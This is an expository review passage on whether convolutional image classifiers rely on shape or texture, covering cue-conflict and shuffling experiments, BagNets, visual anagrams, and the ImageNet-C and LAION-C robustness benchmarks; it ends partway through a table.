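Out of 1,200 images, the first network's score is calculated from 120 answers and the second's from all 1,200. The same problem arises with the silhouettes that Baker and colleagues filled with textures. Of the 40 top answers, five matched the shape, four matched the texture and 31 matched neither, so the shape bias of 56 per cent is based on only nine answers.

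The ratio can also rise while a network gets worse at recognising shapes, if it gets worse at recognising textures even faster. Something like this seems to happen in adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with tiny changes designed to cause errors. Kim and colleagues measured a shape bias of 0.22 for an ordinary ResNet-50 on the style-transfer images and 0.74 for one trained with strong changes of this kind. But the adversarially trained network did worse than the ordinary one on separate images that contained only shape.

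### Texture in the background and icons on the screen

Style transfer covers the whole picture, so elephant skin fills both the cat and the space around it. Burgert and colleagues object that this favours the texture class, because convolutional networks combine evidence from all positions. If the cat takes up a third of the image, its shape can affect only the features on or near that third, while every position provides evidence for elephant.

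Geirhos and colleagues had run a control experiment in which they cut textures to fit the silhouettes and left the background white, as in the experiment with VGG-19. People still preferred shape, but the networks' preference for texture became weaker, which suggests that background texture did increase the original figures. The researchers consider the filled silhouettes harder to interpret, because cutting a texture to an outline does not separate shape from texture as cleanly as style transfer does. But there is evidence that style transfer mixes the two as well, so this hardly seems a reason to prefer the larger figures.

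Burgert and colleagues object that the textures also contain colour and local shape. Their objection still applies when the background is white, because the silhouettes were filled with the same textures.

Their third objection is that the icons on the answer screen were silhouettes, which may have led people to look for a matching outline, especially when they were unsure. This is plausible but probably doesn't explain most of the difference. In pilot tests by Baker and colleagues, people readily gave the correct shape names for the filled silhouettes, and the students in the later experiments wrote down their answers without a screen of icons.

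### Cues that people cannot recognise

A different explanation for the human figure is that many of the textures are hard to identify. Geirhos and colleagues had noted that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name the shape and texture classes of style-transfer images. The participants were right about 78 per cent of the shapes but only 42 per cent of the textures. In one image, the shape of a keyboard has practically disappeared under the texture of an elephant, and in another, clocks completely hide a bear.

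In another control from the original study, Geirhos and colleagues told a separate group of ten people to ignore the shapes and click on the texture. These people still gave many shape answers, and the researchers concluded that shape is extremely difficult to ignore. But if people can identify fewer than half of the textures even when asked for them, some of these answers may have been guesses by people who could recognise only the shape. Such guesses may also account for part of the 95.9 per cent of answers that matched the shape in the main experiment.

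Kim and colleagues also criticise the restriction to a short list of classes. If a network ranks rabbit first, cat second and dog third, but the list contains only cat and dog, the scoring rule records "cat". When they scored convolutional networks on all labels, on average 4 per cent of the answers matched the shape and 21 per cent matched the texture. With the restricted list, the figures were 20 and 30 per cent.

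Restricting the list of labels therefore makes many failures look like successes, but it did not cause ResNet-50's texture preference. When all labels were allowed, about 81 or 82% of the answers that matched either shape or texture matched the texture, slightly more than the 78% with the restricted list.

### REFINED-BIAS

As a replacement, Kim and colleagues built a benchmark called REFINED-BIAS. It has 6,000 images, 300 for each of 20 classes. People recognise ten of the classes (such as hourglass and iPod) mainly by shape and the other ten (such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral) mainly by texture. Each image contains only one of the two cues, so shape and texture never conflict.

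To make a shape image, the researchers separated the object from its background, blurred its interior to remove the texture, and drew the outline and remaining inner contours in white on black. To make a texture image, they cut patches of four sizes from the object's interior and rearranged them. They then removed unsuitable images by hand, although a version without this step gave similar results.

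The score uses the network's complete ranking of labels. If the correct label for image i has rank rᵢ, then

sensitivity = (1/N) · Σ 1/rᵢ,

where the sum runs over the N shape images for shape sensitivity and over the N texture images for texture sensitivity. With correct labels at ranks 1, 2 and 100, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 3 ≈ 0.50, whereas simple accuracy would be 0.33 and would treat the second and third answers as equally wrong. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

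People and networks both recognise the new images much better than the old ones. The table includes Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much raters agree. It is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The last row gives averages for convolutional networks scored on all labels.

| | Old images, shape | Old images, texture | New images, shape | New images, texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
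| People's accuracy | 78% | 42% | 99% | 87% |
| Agreement among people (kappa) | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Networks' accuracy | 4% | 21% | 46% | 63% |

The networks' 46 per cent for shape looks very different from the earlier result with outline drawings, where VGG-19's top answer was never correct. The earlier drawings were simplified outlines, while the new ones come from photographs and include contours inside the object. The classes also differ, because Kim and colleagues chose shapes that are easy to identify. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Baker, Cutler and colleagues maintain that networks favour texture more than people do, but note that many tests have used only an object's outer contour, although inner contours and shading also convey its shape.

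For ResNet-50, Kim and colleagues report a texture preference of 0.49 on the new images, compared with 0.77 on the old ones. (The sensitivities in their tables, 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, give 0.50.) The new figure seems to measure something different from the old one, although they regard it as a more accurate measurement of the same preference. A value near 0.5 means that ResNet-50 recognises hourglasses from contours about as well as it recognises strawberries from patches of their surface. It doesn't measure which cue the network would follow if an hourglass had the surface of a strawberry, so both figures can be correct.

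The benchmark's results also depend on which classes it contains. Kim and colleagues tested it with four kinds of training that they expected to increase shape preference, and it showed an increase for all four. With classes whose shapes and textures were less distinctive, none of the four increases was statistically significant. The researchers take this as a reason to use distinctive classes, and it also means that the value for ResNet-50 could change with a different selection. Their test of the benchmark also relies on their expectations about training being correct.

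### Cue use and accuracy

Results with the old images had led to opposite conclusions about whether a preference for texture or for shape helps a network classify ordinary photographs. Among ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways, those with a stronger texture preference tended to be more accurate on ImageNet. Among networks with different architectures but similar training, the more accurate ones tended to prefer shape.

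With their own images, Kim and colleagues found that shape preference went with higher accuracy in both comparisons. Across 32 versions of ResNet-50, the more accurate ones tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. The standard version classified 76.1 per cent of ImageNet's test photographs correctly and had sensitivities of 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture. A version with longer and more varied training reached 80.1 per cent, with sensitivities of 0.83 and 0.67.

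These are correlations, and better training may improve recognition of photographs, contours and textures without one improvement causing another. Still, they count against the idea that a network has to give up texture to use shape.

A high shape score may come partly from recognising pieces of contour, because the benchmark defines shape as both global and local geometry. Kim and colleagues also tested BagNets, whose shape sensitivity was only 0.05 with patches 9 pixels wide but 0.24 with patches 33 pixels wide. The second score is far above chance, although such a network cannot compare distant parts of an outline. The benchmark's creators also note that the drawings may miss three-dimensional form and the effects of viewpoint, that no method yet removes every trace of shape from texture, and that more classes would be useful.

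### A defence of the texture-bias claim

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper from the chip company BrainChip, Kayyam (2026) accepts the objection about textured backgrounds but still concludes that convolutional networks are biased towards texture. He also criticises the alternative method of Burgert and colleagues, which removes one cue at a time, because some information about the removed cue remains in the image. He prefers to use textures that stay inside the object.

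His own experiment used 28×28-pixel images. During training, every square contained stripes and every circle contained dots, so either cue was enough to tell them apart. Small networks learned the task almost perfectly. When he swapped the textures, the networks' answers followed the texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. He obtained similar results with textured versions of a standard collection of handwritten digits and another of clothing. These findings support the view that the texture preference is not just a side effect of style transfer or textured backgrounds.

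Kayyam's results do not establish his further claim that the preference for texture comes from the architecture and so cannot be removed by more data or altered training images. A fully connected network, which has no small filters, and a vision transformer also did better with texture than with shape, which suggests that the task or the training is at least part of the cause. The networks were trained for ten passes through 5,000 small images in which either cue was enough to classify the image. This can show which cue a network picks up under those conditions, but it does not rule out that different training would lead the network to pick up the other.

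### Preference and ordinary recognition

Burgert and colleagues distinguish between preferring a cue when two cues conflict and relying on it when they agree. A network could, for example, score each class by adding 3 points for its texture and 2 for its shape. In an ordinary photograph, the correct class gets 5 points. It would still get 3 from texture alone or 2 from shape alone, and either is enough to win if the other classes get close to nothing. In a cue-conflict image, the texture class always wins by 3 points to 2, so the network's shape bias is zero even though it can recognise every object by shape alone.

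A network may contain shape information that a stronger cue hides, which Baker and colleagues call the latency problem. In their experiments, VGG-19 recognised far more silhouettes in plain black than with textures from other objects. A shape bias of 22 per cent therefore doesn't mean that ResNet-50 uses shape in 22 per cent of its ordinary decisions, or that it would fail on most photographs if their textures disappeared.

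A network's preference for shape or texture is more informative about how it will classify objects with an unusual combination of the two, such as a leopard-print sofa. A network that gives more weight to texture is likely to make errors on these objects that people do not make. People and networks also differ when the texture is confined to the object, although the exact percentages depend heavily on how the researchers made and scored the images.

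*Shape or Texture* (2021) looked for shape information directly by training a small additional network to mark which pixels belong to an object, using only the internal features of networks trained on ImageNet. The late features contained almost all the shape information needed for this. But the ImageNet networks linked these shapes to the right class only in their last layers, and did so much less well without texture.

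*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests shape processing without making networks choose between shape and texture. It uses pairs of images that show different objects but are made of the same patches, rearranged. A BagNet did no better than chance on them. The networks that did well relied on interactions between distant parts of the image, and their performance collapsed when the researchers blocked those interactions.

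## Experiments that remove or scramble one kind of information

Cue-conflict images show which of two competing cues a network follows. Another kind of experiment takes one cue away, leaves the others as intact as possible, and measures how much accuracy the network loses. The usual measure is

relative accuracy = accuracy on the altered images / accuracy on the originals,

so a network that gets 90 per cent of the originals and 72 per cent of the altered images right has a relative accuracy of 80 per cent.

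If removing a cue lowers accuracy only slightly, the network can do without that cue but may still use it. When texture and shape are each enough for the right answer, a network that uses both loses no accuracy if one is removed. A large drop in accuracy means that the network needs something the alteration destroyed, but the alteration may have destroyed more than the cue the researchers wanted to remove.

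### BagNets

Brendel and Bethge removed the arrangement of features by changing the network instead of the images. Their BagNets compute each class score as an average over small image patches. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its 3×3 filters replaced by 1×1 filters, which cover a single position and so do not widen the receptive field. The number of remaining 3×3 filters determines whether each final feature depends on a patch of 9×9, 17×17 or 33×33 pixels. The network computes 2,048 features for each patch. Brendel and Bethge trained BagNets on ImageNet in the ordinary way.

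With 17-pixel patches, the network's five best guesses included the correct label for 80.5 per cent of the test photographs, about the same as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, this rose to 87.6 per cent. The best bag-of-features classifiers before deep learning had reached about 75 per cent. The figures in the table come from *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* and use a stricter measure, which counts only the best guess. A standard ResNet-50 reaches about 76 per cent on this measure.

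| Patch width | Share of a 224×224 image | Best guess correct | Correlation with VGG-16's class scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 0.2% | 41.4% | 0.70 |
| 17 pixels | 0.6% | 55.1% | 0.79 |
| 33 pixels | 2.2% | 61.3% | 0.88 |

Because the score is an average over patches, one can see which patches produced it. BagNets often recognise the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in ImageNet's photographs hold the fish up. They recognise book jackets mainly by the lettering, so they confuse the jackets with websites and printed T-shirts. The number of supporting patches seems to matter more than the strength of each. When Brendel and Bethge reduced every patch score of the 33-pixel network to 0 or 1, top-five accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points at the best thresholds.

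These accuracies show that small patches contain enough information to classify most of ImageNet, but not whether standard networks use that information in the same way. The correlations in the table are weak evidence that they do, since any two accurate classifiers give high scores to the correct class. Brendel and Bethge also found that standard networks tended to have difficulty with classes on which the 33-pixel BagNet made many errors, but some classes may be difficult for any method.

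In a more specific test, the researchers covered 100 squares of 8×8 pixels, about an eighth of the image, and recorded the probability that a standard network still gave to its leading class. When they used the 17-pixel BagNet's patch scores to choose the squares, the average probability fell to 0.15 for VGG-16, 0.26 for ResNet-50 and 0.37 for ResNet-152. It fell less when they used four established methods, even though those methods had access to the tested network's own weights. The same places therefore matter to BagNets and to standard networks. But covering the eyes would also lower the probability for a network that checked their position relative to the nose, so the test does not show whether standard networks use such spatial relations.

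### Texturised photographs

To test whether VGG-16 needs the arrangement of features, Brendel and Bethge gave it texturised photographs. *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, introduced the method. A program starts with random noise and changes the pixels until the Gram matrices, the same tables that style transfer uses, match those of a source image in several layers of VGG-19. If the source is a photograph of an object, the result keeps its small details but scatters them over the image. Matching more layers preserves larger pieces. By the formula for receptive fields, features up to the fourth pooling layer can span 124 pixels, so matching all these layers may preserve quite large parts of the object.

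VGG-16's accuracy was 90.1 per cent on the original photographs and 79.4 per cent on the texturised ones. Its fully connected layers could have learned to depend heavily on spatial arrangement, but did not.

Brendel and Bethge add that people have much more trouble with such images. But the comparison favours the network, because the program preserves the statistics that VGG networks compute, not those that human vision depends on. The method also fails for ResNets and DenseNets. Brendel and Bethge suggest this may be because distant parts of the image interact more strongly in those networks. If so, the finding would apply only to VGG.

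Gatys and colleagues had found an even smaller drop in accuracy with a different test. They discarded the positions of features by computing the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer, then trained a linear classifier on it. The classifier's top five guesses included the correct label for 87.7 per cent of the photographs, compared with 88.6 per cent for the full network. The classifier could still have used the arrangement of parts, because the receptive fields in that layer are 268 pixels wide, wider than the image. A single feature can therefore record how distant parts are arranged, even though the Gram matrix discards the feature's own position.

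Some features encode position. One source texture contained a yellow box near its bottom left corner, and the box reappeared near the same corner in the synthesised textures. Gatys and colleagues found that some feature maps were active only along the edges of the image, perhaps because the network pads each image with zeros. BagNets are better evidence that recognition does not require information about how distant parts of an image are arranged, because their features span at most 33 pixels.

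### Suppressing shape, texture and colour

Burgert and colleagues altered the photographs directly and chose two transformations for each cue.

| Cue to suppress | Main transformation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Cut the image into square tiles and shuffle them | Rotate each tile in place |
| Texture | Bilateral filter | Gaussian blur |
| Colour | Convert to greyscale | Shuffle the red, green and blue channels |

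A bilateral filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and gives less weight to those of a very different colour. It therefore smooths fur but leaves strong edges largely in place.

The researchers checked the transformations on 800 ImageNet photographs. To assess texture, they measured contrast within small windows and the share of the image's energy in high spatial frequencies, which carry fine detail. To assess shape, they measured how similar the edges were before and after the transformation, and how well the pixel-to-pixel changes in brightness correlated between the two versions. A value of 1 means no loss.

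| | Local contrast | Fine detail | Edge similarity | Gradient correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 6×6 shuffle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Rotation in a 6×6 grid | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

The transformations mostly affect the intended cue, but the bilateral filter leaves about half of the texture by these measures, while the shuffle leaves only about a fifth of the shape. A network could therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle even if it relied on both cues equally. The two texture measures also cannot exceed 1 by definition, so they would not show fine detail that the cuts between tiles add to the image.

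### Twenty people and twelve networks

For the main experiment, Burgert and colleagues used 50 photographs for each of 16 everyday classes. Twenty people saw each photograph in one of five versions: unaltered, shuffled in a 3×3 grid, shuffled in a 6×6 grid, filtered to reduce texture, or converted to greyscale. Each photograph appeared as briefly as in the cue-conflict experiment, but the answer screen listed class names instead of icons and included a "not clear" button.

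The researchers gave the same images to 12 networks. For each class, they added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet labels that belong to it, and counted an answer as correct only if the total for the right class exceeded 0.5. The table shows relative accuracies for people and some of the networks.

| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture filtered | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
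| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP, with a vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and depend mainly on local shape. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the first one's low score after a 6×6 shuffle comes from its training. The modern version trained for longer and on more heavily altered images. Newer training did not prevent a large drop for EfficientNet, which kept only 24 per cent of its accuracy even though its training had included some 300 million additional images. CLIP came closest to people across the four conditions.

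People kept 97 per cent of their accuracy after the 3×3 shuffle, so they hardly needed the global arrangement to recognise these photographs either. The students in the experiment by Baker and colleagues had found scrambled silhouettes, which have no surface detail to help, much harder.

The scoring rule affects the comparison with people. If the highest-scoring class counts as the answer even when its probability is below 0.5, the basic ResNet-50 keeps 36 per cent of its accuracy after the 6×6 shuffle, and ConvNeXtV2 keeps 75 per cent, almost as much as people. Neither rule quite matches the human task, because people could decline to name a class.

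The choice of photographs also matters. Burgert and colleagues mostly used those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, which may contain several strong cues. In a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average relative accuracy was 62 per cent with texture filtered and 24 per cent after the 6×6 shuffle. Filtering texture therefore reduced accuracy by about 38 per cent instead of 20 per cent, though the task was also harder because the network had to distinguish many similar classes. The shuffle still reduced accuracy more than the filter did in 88 per cent of the classes. Classes whose accuracy fell unusually little after the shuffle included corn, guacamole, zebra and stone wall.

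In another test, the researchers suppressed two cues at once. Networks pretrained on ImageNet kept the most accuracy when only shape remained, less when only texture remained, and almost none when only colour remained. This supports the claim that they can use shape without much help from texture, but the cues were again not suppressed equally strongly, and the "only shape" images still contained some texture.

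### What a 6×6 shuffle destroys

The 6×6 shuffle, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, destroys the global arrangement and much of the local shape. Textures survive, and so do shapes that lie entirely inside one tile.

Cutting an image into tiles harms even a network that ignores how the parts are arranged. A 224×224 image contains 192 × 192 = 36,864 windows of 33×33 pixels. A 6×6 shuffle leaves only 5 × 5 = 25 whole windows in each tile, or 900 in all. About 2 per cent of the windows that a 33-pixel BagNet uses therefore remain intact, compared with about 43 per cent after a 3×3 shuffle. A network that only counts features of this size could thus do well on the 3×3 shuffle and badly on the 6×6 one.

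The basic ResNet-50 behaved this way. It lost only 17 per cent of its accuracy after the 3×3 shuffle, which already destroys arrangement over long distances. Most of the further loss after the 6×6 shuffle probably came from damage to parts a few dozen pixels wide. The result is evidence against pure texture recognition, if texture means very fine detail, but it is compatible with the network recognising images from a bag of somewhat larger features.

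The cuts also create straight edges that were not in the original photograph. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these edges by copying the two-pixel-wide seams of a shuffled image onto the unshuffled photograph. This leaves every part in place but adds a grid of false edges. They used 2×2, 4×4 and 8×8 grids, and the table gives accuracies for the two finer ones.

| | 4×4, seams only | 4×4 shuffle | 8×8, seams only | 8×8 shuffle |
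|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 81% | 55% | 54% | 7% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 84% | 55% | 34% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 96% | 86% | 91% | 35% |

Shuffling always reduced accuracy more than the seams alone, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that the seams do not explain the whole effect. But they explain much of it in some cases. For the ResNet-50 with modern training, seams alone caused most of the loss in the 4×4 grid. In the 8×8 grid, they reduced the accuracy of both ResNet-50s to little more than half. The seams also interrupt contours and cover about 12 per cent of the image, so not all of this loss is due to false edges. The result is clearest for ConvNeXtV2, which tolerated the seams of the 8×8 grid well but lost most of its accuracy when the tiles were shuffled.

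Networks may also get used to such edges during modern training, which often includes pasting a rectangle from one photograph into another or blanking out a rectangle. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity between these alterations and the shuffle may have affected the results. The rise from 28 to 62 per cent for ResNet-50 therefore may not come entirely from better use of shape.

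### Medical and aerial images

The same method works for images that have no obvious outline to put into conflict with a texture. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five medical collections and five collections of aerial and satellite images. The collections have different numbers of classes, so the researchers corrected for guessing:

relative accuracy = (altered − chance) / (original − chance).

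In the medical collections, removing colour usually caused a large loss, except in a collection of chest images, which are already grey. Shuffling did less harm than it did with ordinary photographs. Filtering the texture had a moderate effect on images of tissue and blood cells but little effect on images of skin and retinas.

Networks depended most on texture when they were trained on the aerial collections, and colour mattered too. This makes sense for classes such as fields and residential areas, which have a characteristic surface but no fixed outline. Networks first trained on ImageNet depended slightly more on shape, and their performance fell by up to 20 per cent less when the texture was filtered or the colour removed. The same architecture can therefore depend on different cues when it learns from different images.

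### Visual anagrams

A shuffled photograph usually doesn't look like any object. Visual anagrams avoid this problem because the same 16 square pieces form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another. Fenil Doshi and colleagues at Harvard University made 72 pairs of these images from nine kinds of animal, including wolves, elephants and turtles.

A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time, generated the images. At each step, the program used the model to compute a change that would make the image look more like a wolf. It then rearranged the pieces, computed a change that would make the result look more like an elephant, and put the pieces back. Adding the two changes together gradually produced an image that looked like a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. The pictures look like paintings in black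 on a grey background.

A network solves a pair only if it names both animals correctly. With nine possible answers, the chance of doing this by guessing is 1/81, or about 1.2 per cent. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks.

| Network | Pairs solved, of 72 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| BagNets with 9-, 17- and 33-pixel patches | 2, 1 and 4 | 3%, 1% and 6% |
| ResNet-50 | 12 | 17% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labelled photographs | 17 | 24% |
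| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 44 | 61% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained with captions | 56 | 78% |

The best networks came close to human performance. The SigLIP model and the ordinary ViT-B/16 are transformers of similar design with almost the same ImageNet accuracy (75 and 76 per cent), but one solved more than three times as many pairs as the other. So the transformer architecture alone does not produce sensitivity to arrangement, and ImageNet accuracy does not measure it.

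Rearranging the pieces brings new edges together, and a network might recognise the animals from details at these seams. Doshi and colleagues rule this out because the BagNets can detect such details but failed. However, this control only rules out the use of details up to 33 pixels wide. The pieces are 64 pixels wide, and a ResNet-50 might solve some pairs using features of 50 or 100 pixels that cross a seam, without combining the whole outline. The BagNets may also have done badly because they were trained on photographs, not paintings.

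To find out how the successful networks did it, the researchers restricted which patches in DINOv2 could exchange information. The score dropped sharply when patches in the middle layers could exchange information only with neighbours one or two steps away, but hardly changed when they could do so only with more distant patches.

This test doesn't work for convolutional networks, so the researchers also compared the features that each network computed for different pairs of images. In every layer of ResNet-50, two pictures of different animals made from the same pieces had more similar features than two pictures of the same animal made from different pieces. In EVA-CLIP, a large transformer trained with captions, the order reversed in the later layers.

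### Scrambling features instead of pixels

Shuffling the pixels of a photograph damages the parts as well as their arrangement. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, avoided this by scrambling the features inside the network:

1. They trained a base network with a limited receptive field and then froze its weights.
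2. They removed its global average and classifier, which left a grid of features that each describe one patch of the intact image.
3. They trained a second convolutional network on this grid. Its filters combine neighbouring positions, and its receptive field covers the whole image.
4. They trained another copy of the second network after moving the features to new positions, in the same random order for every image.

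If only the presence of features mattered, both copies would do equally well. The researchers compared them on 75,471 hand-drawn sketches, 37,322 photographs of animals, and ImageNet. The base networks had receptive fields between 11 and 227 pixels wide.

With the features in their proper places, the second network improved accuracy slightly on the two photograph collections, and greatly on the sketches if the base network had a small receptive field. Scrambling the features reduced the improvement on the sketches and eliminated it on the photographs. A second network made of 1×1 filters, which adds layers but cannot combine information from different positions, also helped only slightly. The networks had therefore learned to use the arrangement of features, particularly for sketches, which have no texture.

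The researchers also trained networks on features in the proper order and scrambled them only during testing. Accuracy fell a little on the animal photographs, more on ImageNet and most on the sketches. Swapping only neighbouring features reduced accuracy much less, so the loss came mainly from changing the global arrangement.

Within ImageNet, the effect of scrambling depended strongly on the class. Farahat and colleagues divided each class's F1 score, which accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, after scrambling by its score before. With 11-pixel patches, the ratios ranged from 0.05 to 0.91. The least affected classes included rapeseed, brain coral and zebra, and the most affected included water tower, electric locomotive and horse cart.

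Arrangement mattered only up to a limited scale. Even for sketches, increasing the base network's receptive field beyond 47×47 pixels, about 4 per cent of the image, helped little. Farahat and colleagues also cropped images repeatedly, each time to 75 per cent of their width and height, to find the smallest piece that a network still recognised. Networks with larger receptive fields could recognise smaller pieces, such as a zebra's face. The larger fields seem to help networks detect more distinctive parts rather than the whole outline.

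Farahat and colleagues think that parts of intermediate size are the most useful for classification, because tiny features occur in many classes and complete outlines change with pose and viewpoint. They therefore expect that training on object recognition is unlikely to favour global shape, even in a network that could learn it.

### How BagNets fit with the use of arrangement

Brendel and Bethge showed that a network can do quite well on ImageNet by recognising small parts and ignoring how they are arranged. This is compatible with the finding that other networks learn some arrangement. The 33-pixel BagNet classifies 61 per cent of the photographs correctly and ResNet-50 classifies 76 per cent, and larger features could account for some of the difference. Farahat and colleagues similarly found that adding a second stage to their networks to combine distant features raised accuracy only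 a little on ImageNet as a whole, but considerably more for classes such as water towers.

BagNets and ResNet-50 both recognise most ordinary photographs, but BagNets solve almost none of the anagram pairs, while ResNet-50 solves one in six. Features about 30 to 100 pixels wide could account for ResNet-50's advantage on both tests. These features contain several details in a fixed arrangement but need not cover the whole animal.

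## Experiments with noise, blur and imperceptible changes

Noise, blur and fog damage several cues at once, so they are poorly suited to testing texture or shape separately. Researchers use them mainly to measure robustness, which is how well a classifier performs on images unlike those it was trained on. Ordinary networks have often done much worse than people on such images, and some researchers have linked this weakness to a reliance on texture.

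### People and networks under twelve distortions

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people with VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 on images from 16 everyday classes. The viewing time and response method for people were the same as in the cue-conflict experiment. The researchers ran twelve experiments, each with a different distortion and three to six participants, and collected a total of 82,880 answers.

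Most distortions came in several strengths. For uniform noise, a program first reduced the contrast of a greyscale image to 30 per cent, which moved black from 0 to 0.35 and white from 1 to 0.65. It then added a random number between −w and w to each pixel. The largest w was 0.9, but even at w = 0.35 the noise could shift a pixel by more than the 0.3 that now separated black from white.

People and networks did about equally well when the images' colours were removed or replaced by their opposites. People did slightly better than the networks at low contrast. They did much better with uniform noise, blur, rotation and images that contained only fine detail, and the networks' accuracy fell faster as these distortions became stronger.

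People and networks also made different errors. People kept using all 16 answers about equally often, while the networks came to favour a few. With strong noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" almost every time, and with another distortion it mostly answered "dog" or "bird".

### Training on one kind of noise

The networks had learned from clean photographs, so the researchers next trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on distorted ones. Each network trained on a single distortion recognized images with that distortion better than people did. The architecture can therefore represent a good solution for noisy images, and ordinary training can produce it.

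The skill did not transfer to other kinds of noise. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and to a person it looks much like uniform noise. A network trained on either kind was close to chance on the other. Two more networks each trained on eight distortions, including one of these kinds of noise but not the other. They became accurate on all eight but correctly classified only 11 to 14 per cent of images with the noise they had not trained on. Chance was about 6 per cent, and a network trained on that noise exceeded 70 per cent.

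Geirhos and colleagues conclude that adding distortions to the training images may not be enough, because the number of possible distortions is unlimited. They had no human results for salt-and-pepper noise, although informal comparisons suggested that people would find it about as hard as uniform noise.

### Why sensitivity to noise does not establish reliance on texture

An earlier version of this work, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), suggests that networks might treat noise as part of an object's texture, while people see it as a layer in front of the object. The one-sided answers might fit this idea, but the experiments do not test it.

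Noise can also disrupt a network that uses no texture at all. An example is a network that applies the filter for vertical edges, with columns of −1, 0 and 1, followed by a rectifier and global averaging. If the output map is 100 columns wide, a white bar on a black ground gives the value 3 in two columns, so the average is 0.06. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a blank image, ignoring the limits on pixel values, gives each filter output a standard deviation of 0.1 × √6 ≈ 0.245. The average after the rectifier is then 0.245/√(2π) ≈ 0.098. Mild noise thus produces a higher average than the bar because it affects every position.

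A network that relies on texture may still tolerate noise well. If it recognises zebras by stripes 20 pixels wide, it can average the image over blocks of 10×10 pixels, which reduces independent noise to a tenth and leaves the stripes visible. When a network trained on noise recognises noisy images better than people do, we cannot tell from its score whether it used the stripes or the outline of the zebra. To find out, we need an experiment that varies texture and shape separately. Whether a stronger preference for shape would improve robustness is a separate question.

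### ImageNet-C and its error formula

Studies with different distortions are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, therefore introduced a standard test called ImageNet-C. It applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five levels of severity:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
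| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

The networks may not train on these corruptions. Because some corruptions are harder than others, the score divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet. If E(s, c) is the error rate for corruption c at severity s, then

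CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c).

The average of the 15 values is the mean corruption error, or mCE. A second score subtracts the error on clean photographs first, to measure how much a network loses through the corruption:

relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)].

Suppose, with invented figures, that a network's error rates in fog are 45, 55, 60, 70 and 80 per cent and AlexNet's are 60, 70, 80, 92 and 98. The sums are 310 and 400, so the corruption error is 77.5 per cent. If the clean error rates are 24 and 44 per cent respectively, the relative error is (310 − 120)/(400 − 220), or about 106 per cent. The network makes fewer mistakes in fog than AlexNet, but fog reduces its accuracy slightly more.

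The actual results for ResNet-50 were similar, with an mCE of 76.7 per cent and a relative mCE of 105.0 per cent. Hendrycks and Dietterich infer that robustness had hardly changed between AlexNet and ResNet, and that the lower error on corrupted images came mostly from better recognition in general. Larger networks of related designs improved on both scores. ResNeXt-101, for example, had an mCE of 62.2 per cent and a relative mCE of 80.1 per cent.

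In a companion test, the image changes slightly from one frame to the next. When the image's scale changed gradually, ResNet-18's top answer differed between neighbouring frames 15.6 per cent of the time, although nobody had designed the changes to mislead it.

ImageNet-C covers only some of the ways images vary. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that the dataset has no rotated, shifted or partly hidden objects.

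### LAION-C and human performance in 2025

ImageNet-C measures robustness to unfamiliar images only if the training images contain no similar corruptions. That was a reasonable assumption for networks trained on ImageNet, but later models learned from huge collections of web images, many of them blurred, noisy or heavily compressed, so a high score could reflect familiarity with the corruptions. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web, and tested 58 models and 19 people on 16 classes.

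The table compares the best model with the best person. The last two columns give the accuracy of one large vision transformer before and after further training on these distortions.

| Distortion | Effect on the photograph | Better performer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
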